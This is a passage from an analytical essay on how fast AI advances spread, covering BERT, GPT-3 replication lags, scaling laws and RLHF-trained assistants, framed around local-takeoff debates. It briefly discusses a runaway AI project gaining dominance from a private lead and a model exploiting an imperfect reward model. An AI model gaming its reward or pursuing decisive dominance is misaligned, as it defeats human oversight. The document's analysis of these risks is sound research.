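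In October 2018, four months after GPT came out, Google responded with BERT, which used the encoder half of the transformer. BERT learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, which suits it to interpreting text but not writing it. A version about the size of GPT outscored it on a standard set of language-understanding tests. Google also published BERT's code and weights.

Researchers, often Google's own, then applied the transformer beyond text. In 2019 Facebook researchers trained transformers on protein sequences. In October 2020 a Google team cut photographs into small squares, treated the squares as words, and matched the best convolutional networks after training on a very large picture collection. Google's sister company DeepMind won a protein-structure contest in late 2020 with AlphaFold 2, which relied on a specialised form of attention.

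### Why OpenAI built the large text generators first

Google had what it needed to build something like GPT. In January 2018, five months before GPT, Shazeer and other Google researchers described a decoder-only transformer that wrote Wikipedia-style articles. In 2019 Google trained T5, a transformer with 11 billion parameters, when OpenAI's largest model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. Uszkoreit has said the company could have had a model like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020.

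Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that Google did not take the transformer very seriously and did not invest enough in computing power to scale it up. He said Google was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", and that OpenAI "ran with it", partly thanks to former Google people such as Sutskever.

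Former employees blamed the company's size. According to Advisor Perspectives' *AI superstars that Google lost* (2023), several layers of managers had to approve an idea, and researchers had no clear strategic direction. Illia Polosukhin, one of the eight, said in the article that Google would not pursue anything smaller than a billion-dollar business.

The accounts of Brin and the people who left to found companies fit what Google did at the time, though the founders have some reason to remember Google as slow, and Brin was speaking eight years later. BERT safely improved a profitable product by helping a search engine interpret queries. A program that wrote fluent and sometimes false answers would have risked that product's reputation and might have competed with it. OpenAI had no search business to protect, so its early lead in large text generators is better evidence of the two companies'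 incentives than of how hard the transformer was to use.

### What Google kept

Google received a US patent, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Gomez, Jones and colleagues, 2020), in July 2020, with all eight authors named as inventors. By then OpenAI had described GPT-3. Google filed another application in the same family in January 2024 (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2024). It does not appear to have sued anyone over the design, though a private licence might leave no public trace. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), the Chinese science reporter 许 (2026) writes that Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, says nobody pays Google for the technology. Google seems to have made the original filings defensively, to build up its patent portfolio rather than to stop others from using the design.

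The transformer paper's authors also all left Google. Polosukhin left before the paper came out, and Aidan Gomez, an intern in 2017, co-founded the language-model company Cohere in 2019. Most of the others left in 2021, including Łukasz Kaiser, who joined OpenAI, and Shazeer, who started the chatbot company Character.AI. Axios' *Investing in the "AI mafias"* reported in July 2023 that Llion Jones was the last to leave. Google later spent more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of the Character.AI team, but in June 2026 Shazeer left again, this time for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). That month Nvidia hired another start-up's team, including co-author Ashish Vaswani.

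The paper and the code were enough for rivals to adopt the basic design. OpenAI published GPT three years before Kaiser joined, so these departures don't explain the transformer's spread. The authors who left did take with them knowledge that a paper leaves out, such as judgement about which experiments to run, and that probably mattered more once models became expensive to train.

Google benefited from inventing the transformer. It added transformers to its translation service in 2018 and BERT to its search engine in 2019, and it had been designing its own AI chips for years. But these advantages came from its products, hardware and staff, and a competitor with comparable resources could use the transformer just as well.

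The transformer's spread is also evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that differences in design would keep improvements inside the project that made them. After 2018 the leading developers of language models converged on the transformer, so a better training method or a form of attention that needed less computation, found in one laboratory, would usually work in others. In Hanson's favour, the case is good evidence that a large advance can spread quickly, but only under the most favourable conditions, because Google published the method, released working code and did not enforce its patent. It is weaker evidence about how quickly rivals could match a method that its developer kept secret.

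### Whether such a paper would still appear

Google's laboratories have become much less open. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which had absorbed the group where much of the transformer team worked, was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The report drew on seven current and former staff, who said the aim was to protect the company's edge (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

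A six-month embargo alone would not have changed much. It would have moved the transformer paper from June to December 2017, and OpenAI's GPT perhaps to the end of 2018. Refusing to publish would have mattered more, although Facebook's work in May 2017 suggests that competitors would not have needed many years to catch up. An embargo also works only if managers recognise which papers are strategic. In 2017 senior people at Google seem to have regarded the transformer as one interesting project among many. Today they would notice a design that clearly beat the transformer at generating text.

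Other companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, design and training method. A study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues, which 许 describes, looked at all 317 private AI companies that had ever been worth more than a billion dollars. Over half had never had a leading role in a scientific paper, and the companies together produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers of 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where companies now announce much of their work, so it understates how much they disclose. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had also sought control over what outside evaluators publish, for fear of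 exposing trade secrets.

Some people concerned about AI safety welcome the change. The forum post *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* praises DeepMind for avoiding publicity, and probably for withholding research, on the grounds that openness feeds an arms race its author expects to be fatal. If the post is right about the race, secrecy slows the followers. It also lengthens private leads, and local takeoff requires a long private lead.

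If a leading American company had the result in *Attention Is All You Need* today, it would therefore probably not publish it promptly. University researchers and developers who release their models' weights could still publish such a result, and employees who leave a company might take the knowledge with them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the data company Zeki. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suspect that stricter publication rules made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. That can't be the whole reason, since OpenAI isn't a good place for people who want to publish either, and staff also mentioned money and low morale.

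## GPT-3 and the scaling of language models, 2020 to 2022

By 2019 several companies were training transformers to predict text, and each record-setting model was larger than the one before. In January 2020 OpenAI published formulas for how much a model improves as it gets larger. In May it published GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind. GPT-3 used almost no new methods. Anyone could read how it worked, but building a similar model took millions of dollars of computing, so the case shows how far cost alone can hold competitors back.

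### The scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The loss is 0.69 if p is always one half, and 2.30 if p is always one tenth.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. As long as nothing else was in short supply, the loss followed a simple formula, called a power law, in each of three quantities:

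- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶, where N is the number of parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)⁰·⁰⁹⁵, where D is the number of tokens in the training text
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)⁰·⁰⁵⁰, where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Doubling a model's parameters multiplies its loss by 2⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or 0.95, a cut of 5% whether the model started with a million parameters or a billion. Loss falls more slowly with compute, and halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

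These are steep diminishing returns, but a developer could predict them. A laboratory could train a series of small models, extend the line through their results, and know roughly what loss a model trained with a hundred times more compute would reach before paying for it. According to the formulas, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. Kaplan and colleagues also varied the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and the loss changed by only a few per cent, so there was little to gain from searching for a better-proportioned transformer first.

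The formulas predicted loss, but nobody knew which abilities would come with a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. They also knew that the trend had to level off, and guessed that it would do so by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. They had no theory of why the loss follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason unclear.

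Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had reported such regularities before OpenAI, finding in 2017 that the errors of neural networks fall predictably with more data, in language and in other fields. OpenAI went further mainly by working out how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, and by training GPT-3 accordingly.

### What GPT-3 could do

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute follows from those two numbers. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is therefore

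6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training GPT-3 took nearly 14,000 times the compute of Google's larger transformer of 2017. A single Nvidia V100 graphics card would have needed 80 years at top speed, so OpenAI used a large cluster of them that Microsoft provided. The model's loss was very close to what the original formula predicted, even though the run used about a hundred times more compute than the runs used to derive it.

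Earlier language models such as BERT needed fine-tuning, a further round of training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-3 could often perform a new task from a small number of examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. For example, a user could type three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word, and the model would continue the pattern by translating it. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning and usually gave the model between 10 and 100 examples.

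On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. The best fine-tuned version of Google's T5 that also answered from memory got 60.5%. On a test of supplying the last word of a passage, GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0% to 86.4%. But fine-tuned models beat it on many tests, and it did no better than guessing when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

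GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly. A 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit additions right about half the time and three-digit additions almost never. The full model got every two-digit addition right and 80% of the three-digit ones. Part of the jump comes from which models Brown and colleagues trained and how they scored them. The full model used nearly fourteen times as much compute as the next smaller one, with no models in between. They also counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, so a gradual improvement in the underlying skill can produce a sudden jump in the score. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a three-digit answer right about one time in eight, while a model that gets each digit right 93% of the time will get the whole answer right 80% of the time.

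Ben Cottier, whose study of how such models spread supplied the definitions used earlier, estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than expected from the trend in compute for earlier language models, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. He combined several versions of the trend with one researcher's opinion. The estimate measures how much OpenAI was willing to spend rather than how much better the model was, but it is small compared with AlexNet's three years.

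### Seven months and twenty-three months

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier counts a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text one token at a time, uses all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Seven of his nine cases qualify, and he included the other two, which were clearly weaker, for what they showed about attempts to catch up. In a wider survey up to September 2022 he found 13 qualifying models. The main ones by other developers, in order of announcement, were these:

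| Announced | Model | Developer | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | 204 billion | Private |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 billion | Private |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | 245 billion | Private |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | Private |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | 260 billion | Private |
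| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | Private |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | Private |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | On request |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | 176 billion | Public |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (China) | 130 billion | On request |

Two of his results are now usually used to summarize the case. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta completed OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, 23 months after GPT-3's publication and offered its weights to researchers.

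The seven-month figure runs from OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 to the end of DeepMind's training of Gopher, so it measures neither the public lag nor OpenAI's private lead. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for another year, which made the public lag 19 months. Cottier's best guess, made with low confidence, is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing. If so, OpenAI's private lead over DeepMind was about 14 months.

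The first public match is harder to date. HyperClova appeared after 12 months, but Cottier gave only even odds that it was as capable as GPT-3. One database lists its training compute as about a sixth of GPT-3's, while Cottier's own rough estimates are higher than GPT-3's. If HyperClova doesn't count, the first match was probably Jurassic-1-Jumbo, after 15 months. Parameter counts are weak evidence of a match. PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model from spring 2021, had 207 billion parameters but received only a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and was clearly worse. Cottier also warns that his database is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable.

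The 23-month figure is so much longer partly because few developers wanted to copy GPT-3. A company that could afford the training run had more to gain from a larger model, or one in Korean or Chinese, than from an exact copy. All nine GPT-3-like models that Cottier found before OPT-175B were variations of this kind, and none of their developers made the weights widely available. An exact copy mainly appeals to a developer that intends to share it. Meta could probably have paid for one in 2020, so part of the 23 months was the time it took a rich company to decide to share such a model.

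OPT-175B may not have matched GPT-3 either. It scored about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, which barely met Cottier's threshold for a replication. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely much less capable overall than GPT-3. If that later judgment is correct, people outside the large companies waited more than 23 months for a model as good as GPT-3. GLM-130B, which he thought was probably better than GPT-3, came out 26 months after it.

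### What it cost, and what held others back

Cottier estimated what OpenAI and Meta each spent on compute, with 90% ranges:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

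Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much, mostly because it used Nvidia's newer A100 card, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work.

Access to compute was the biggest obstacle for most developers. By Cottier's figures, compute made up 87% of the combined bill for compute and salaries. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers trying to replicate GPT-3, trained a model with 20 billion parameters on graphics cards that the cloud company CoreWeave lent them for free, but could not get enough cards to go further. Sid Black, the model's main developer, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the group had the skills to replicate GPT-3. Cottier suspected that this was too optimistic, since the group never got far enough to encounter the problems of a full-sized run.

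The second obstacle to matching GPT-3 was expertise. Its parameters alone take up about 350 gigabytes, and a V100 GPU holds 32, so engineers must split the model across many cards and keep all of them busy. Krizhevsky had faced the same problem with two cards in 2012, but doing this with hundreds or thousands is a specialism. Money can make up for some of the missing skill. Cottier estimated that a group with $10 million for compute would need only about four people, with two years' experience of large models between them. A group with $2 million could waste so little that it would need the staff and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories.

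Three things helped rivals, and Cottier ranks publicity first. The paper itself attracted little notice. Toby Shevlane, who wrote an Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, found that interest rose sharply about seven weeks later, when people with early access to GPT-3 showed on Twitter that it could write working software.

The next source of help was sponsors of compute, including CoreWeave and two French state agencies that gave about €3 million for BLOOM. The other was free software for splitting a model across many GPUs, above all Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which was used to build OPT-175B, BLOOM and Jurassic-1-Jumbo. OpenAI had not released its own software of this kind, but it had published GPT-3's training settings, and EleutherAI saved about a month by copying them.

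Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind were behind because they weren't convinced that a much larger language model would be worth the expense. Both had the money, chips, data and engineers to build one. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told him that DeepMind was already scaling up its models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google, which by Uszkoreit's account could have built such a model in 2019 or 2020, took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Rivals' doubts give a leader little protection, because they disappear once the leader shows the result, and GPT-3 alone was enough to change both companies' plans.

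### If OpenAI had published nothing

Cottier estimated that, without the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, another developer would have taken about six months to reach either result, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This is better treated as an extra delay than as a count from May 2020, because Cottier derived it from his estimate of how much GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind and Google, and DeepMind took seven months even with both papers in print. On that reading, OpenAI would have had a private lead of about 20 months instead of 14 if it had published neither paper. Cottier relied largely on judgement and a few interviews, and his range is wide enough that secrecy might have gained OpenAI almost nothing or another year and a half.

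Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have had its GPT-3 paper ready four months earlier and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. He thinks both companies held back partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out", and described the strain of waiting when a competitor might publish first.

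To keep its method secret for longer, OpenAI would also have had to keep its staff. Dario Amodei, who according to Brown and colleagues "designed and led the research", left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues. They included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who are listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws. So about a year after OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3, many of the people who knew best how it was built were working for a competitor. Cottier's four routes don't include departures like these. The departures can't explain HyperClova or Gopher, but they would have made it hard for OpenAI to keep the method to itself for several years.

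### Two readings of the case

One can put GPT-3's lead at under a year over the richest laboratories and two years over everyone else. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, no university, volunteer group, very small company or state laboratory had publicly built a comparable model by itself. The successful developers were companies with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes in partnership with universities or governments.

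The richest laboratories matter most for local takeoff, because a runaway project must outpace its strongest competitor. By that standard, GPT-3 is evidence against a long lead, though weaker evidence than the seven-month figure suggests. The lead was probably over a year, measured from the end of one training run to the end of the other, and it might have been longer if OpenAI had kept quiet about GPT-3. A year was too short for OpenAI to gain anything like dominance from GPT-3, but GPT-3 could not do AI research, and a system that could might gain far more from a lead of the same length.

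The two-year figure is evidence that expensive training reduces the number of competitors but still leaves a few. By 2022, companies in at least five countries had trained models with more than 10²³ FLOP, so even at GPT-3's price there was a group of comparable developers. This is closer to what Hanson expected than to what Yudkowsky expected. If matching the leader became so expensive that only one or two organisations could afford it, that group might disappear.

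For any fixed level of ability, though, the price falls quickly. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann found that OpenAI's formula had favoured size too heavily. Their own fit was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/D⁰·²⁸.

In the formula for predicted loss, GPT-3's limited number of parameters adds 0.06 and its limited training data adds 0.25, about four times as much. Cottier used the formula to find the model that would reach the same predicted loss with the least training compute. It has 15 billion parameters and trains on 1.17 trillion tokens, which takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

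Hardware has become cheaper as well. Nvidia's H100, a standard card for this work in 2025, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a competent team gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the smaller model would need about 73,000 hours on one card. At a typical 2025 rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, the final run would cost roughly $150,000 to $220,000, compared with $12 million for GPT-3. Experiments and failed runs might triple the bill, but a well-funded university group could still afford it.

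## Chat assistants trained on human feedback, 2017 to 2023

GPT-3 was expensive to build and awkward to use. It had learned to continue text, so someone who typed a question might get more questions instead of an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned such models into assistants that do what the user asks. The method became famous when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but by then it was five years old, and Anthropic and DeepMind had already trained assistants with it. OpenAI's lead was mostly commercial, and rivals have found it much harder to win over ChatGPT's users than to match its abilities.

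### How human feedback trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more next time. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody has a formula for the quality of an answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and its predictions become the reward.

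OpenAI applied this to GPT-3 in three steps, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The company hired about 40 contractors and named the resulting models InstructGPT.

In the first step, the contractors wrote good responses to requests from OpenAI's customers and to requests they made up themselves. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts, with their responses, to write similar ones. But training a model only to imitate examples counts a made-up fact and an unusual synonym as the same sort of error. Training on people's judgements of answers can correct this, and judging an answer is usually quicker than writing one.

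In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine ranked answers make 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

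The function σ turns the gap between the two rewards into the probability that a person would choose the first answer. Suppose the contractors preferred answer A to answer B, and the reward model gives A 1.5 and B 0.5. The gap is 1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rewards were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss, which tends to raise the rewards of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so no reward model could predict every choice.

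In the third step, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The danger is that the reward model only approximates human judgement. With enough training, the language model may come upon answers that score well and that people dislike. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the model produced in the first step:

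R = r − β log(p_new / p_start).

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p_start is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer earns a reward of 3 and β is 0.1. If the new model is 20 times as likely to give that answer as the starting model, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, which leaves 2.7. If it is 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is about 0.7, which leaves 2.3.

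In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the penalty to discourage the model from settling on one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The penalty does not fully solve the problem. OpenAI (2022) acknowledged at ChatGPT's launch that the assistant was often too wordy, partly because its human trainers had preferred longer answers.

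### Shared origins

Six researchers, including two at OpenAI and three at its competitor DeepMind, developed the method together. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of these choices was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward formula. The team compared its learned rewards to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from human comparisons in simpler settings, and the team's main contribution was to make this work with deep networks.

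By 2020 OpenAI was using human feedback to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare the models' summaries with the posters' own. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Part of the advantage came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. OpenAI published all 64,832 comparisons, so anyone could train a reward model for this task without hiring contractors.

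In March 2022, InstructGPT extended the method to almost any request. Contractors preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The size difference between those two models is proportionally larger than the one between GPT-3 and its predecessor, GPT-2. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

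By this measure RLHF was a very large step, but the measure was people's satisfaction with answers to typical customer requests. The small model had not acquired the large one's knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues also found that RLHF lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though they recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. Careful prompting also made up some of the difference between the models. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt. RLHF seems mostly to have made existing abilities easier to use, but it also reduced the rate of made-up information from 41% to 21% on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt.

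Anthropic published its own assistant one month later. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a 52-billion-parameter model trained on two sets of comparisons. People picked the more helpful of two replies for one set, and for the other they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so that training could discourage it. Anthropic retrained its models on fresh comparisons about once a week and put its helpfulness data online.

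DeepMind's Sparrow followed in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, which was given 23 rules and could search the web. When people tried to make it break a particular rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. Google had unveiled its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. Its researchers used people's ratings of LaMDA's replies for ordinary fine-tuning and for ranking candidate replies, but not for reinforcement learning.

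Anthropic couldn't have copied InstructGPT in a month, but its assistant wasn't an independent discovery, because the same small group of people carried the method between companies. Two of the six from 2017, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, were by then at Anthropic. Jan Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he helped lead the InstructGPT project, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, was a senior member of the Sparrow team. OpenAI had almost no private lead over these two rivals in the method itself.

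### ChatGPT and its followers

OpenAI used the same methods for ChatGPT as for InstructGPT, with small changes to the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI added these to the InstructGPT examples. The underlying model came from a series called GPT-3.5 and had finished training in early 2022, so OpenAI had most of what it needed for most of a year before the launch. The main novelty for the public was a free website where anyone could talk to the model, whereas DeepMind had not released Sparrow.

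The best-known followers arrived within eight months:

| Assistant | Developer | Release | Weeks after ChatGPT | Source of its training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Google | 6 February 2023 (testers), 21 March (public) | 10 and 16 | Google's own LaMDA |
| Alpaca | Stanford University | 13 March 2023 | 15 | Meta's LLaMA, tuned on an OpenAI model's answers |
| Claude | Anthropic | 14 March 2023 | 15 | Anthropic's own model and feedback |
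| Vicuna | A group of academic researchers | 30 March 2023 | 17 | Meta's LLaMA, tuned on ChatGPT conversations |
| Llama 2-Chat | Meta | 18 July 2023 | 33 | Meta's own model and feedback |

Claude and Alpaca came out a day apart, but they are evidence of different things about how quickly rivals could match ChatGPT. Anthropic already had the method, a large model and its own feedback data. It released Claude after a few months of private testing with companies such as Notion and Quora, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023), so a version of Claude must have been working soon after ChatGPT's launch, if not before. In December 2022 Anthropic had also published *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced people's judgements of harmfulness with those of a model following written principles. The 15 weeks between ChatGPT's launch and Claude's release therefore mostly measure how long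 Anthropic waited to release an assistant, rather than how long it took to learn to build one.

Bard's date is weak evidence that Google had matched ChatGPT by then. Pichai (2023), Google's chief executive, wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that the first version would run on a much smaller version of LaMDA, because it needed less computing power and so Google could offer it to more people. Google had a conversational model before ChatGPT came out but was in a hurry to turn it into a product.

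Meta collected its own set of more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat and published the weights of the finished models. The largest version was nearly even with ChatGPT in Meta's test, where people preferred it 36% of the time and called a tie 31.5% of the time. By that measure, an open-weight model matched ChatGPT in under eight months, about a third of the 23 months Meta took to replicate GPT-3. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by then.

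Alpaca and Vicuna were attempts to get the same behaviour without collecting any feedback. Both started from LLaMA, a family of models that Meta gave to researchers in February 2023 and that soon leaked to the public. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version on 52,000 examples they generated with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the same series as ChatGPT. This cost less than $600, and in preliminary tests Alpaca behaved much like the OpenAI model.

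The Vicuna Team (2023) made Vicuna by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Fine-tuning cost about $300. Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality with GPT-4 as the judge, though the team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

These prices leave out the largest expense, which was training the base model. Meta had trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, or a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. The imitators could move so quickly only because Meta had already paid for that run and lost control of the model.

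### "We Have No Moat"

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued in an internal memo that Google was losing its edge to freely available models such as LLaMA, rather than to OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). The memo leaked, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a company from competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023), who introduced the memo for SemiAnalysis, said they disagreed with it, but many programmers found it persuasive. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, thought the analysis would stand up even if the memo was fake.

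If Sernau was right, rivals could catch up in language models for a few hundred dollars, and nobody could hold a lead for long. Later that month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They built imitations of ChatGPT from GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, and varied the amount of training text from 300,000 to 150 million tokens. Most of the text came from conversations that users had posted online.

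Gudibande and colleagues first asked about 70 people to compare the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. This surprised the researchers, who then tested the models on benchmarks of factual knowledge, problem solving and programming. Broad imitation did not raise the original LLaMA's scores on any of these benchmarks, and sometimes lowered them.

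On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, ChatGPT scored 31%. The LLaMA models scored as follows:

| Model | Before imitation | After broad ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |

The raters had mostly responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time. After the most imitation training, this rose to 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one case the imitation model answered a technical question in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got all of it wrong. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors. The comparison left out programming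 prompts because the raters could not judge them reliably.

Starting from a larger model helped far more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company is well protected against imitation if its advantage lies in its underlying model, but much more exposed if it fine-tunes somebody else's model on private data. They also noted that two groups with equally good underlying models can easily copy each other's style.

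This settles much of the disagreement with Sernau, who was right that the newest part of ChatGPT was easy to copy but wrong to expect that copying it would be enough. Imitation transferred the ability to follow instructions in a helpful style, which is most of what RLHF had added to GPT-3, but not the knowledge and skill that came from the original, expensive training.

The experiment had limits, and later work has weakened its pessimistic conclusion about imitation. The largest imitation had 13 billion parameters, and the team used only plain fine-tuning on the answers. In the team's own table, training the larger LLaMA on 6,000 well-chosen examples closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT, a hint of what imitation could achieve.

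In June 2023, Microsoft researchers led by Subhabrata Mukherjee presented Orca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on about five million answers from ChatGPT and a million from GPT-4. Many of these answers included step-by-step reasoning. Orca matched ChatGPT on difficult reasoning problems and came within a few points of it on professional and academic exams. Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, has since become much more common, and in 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

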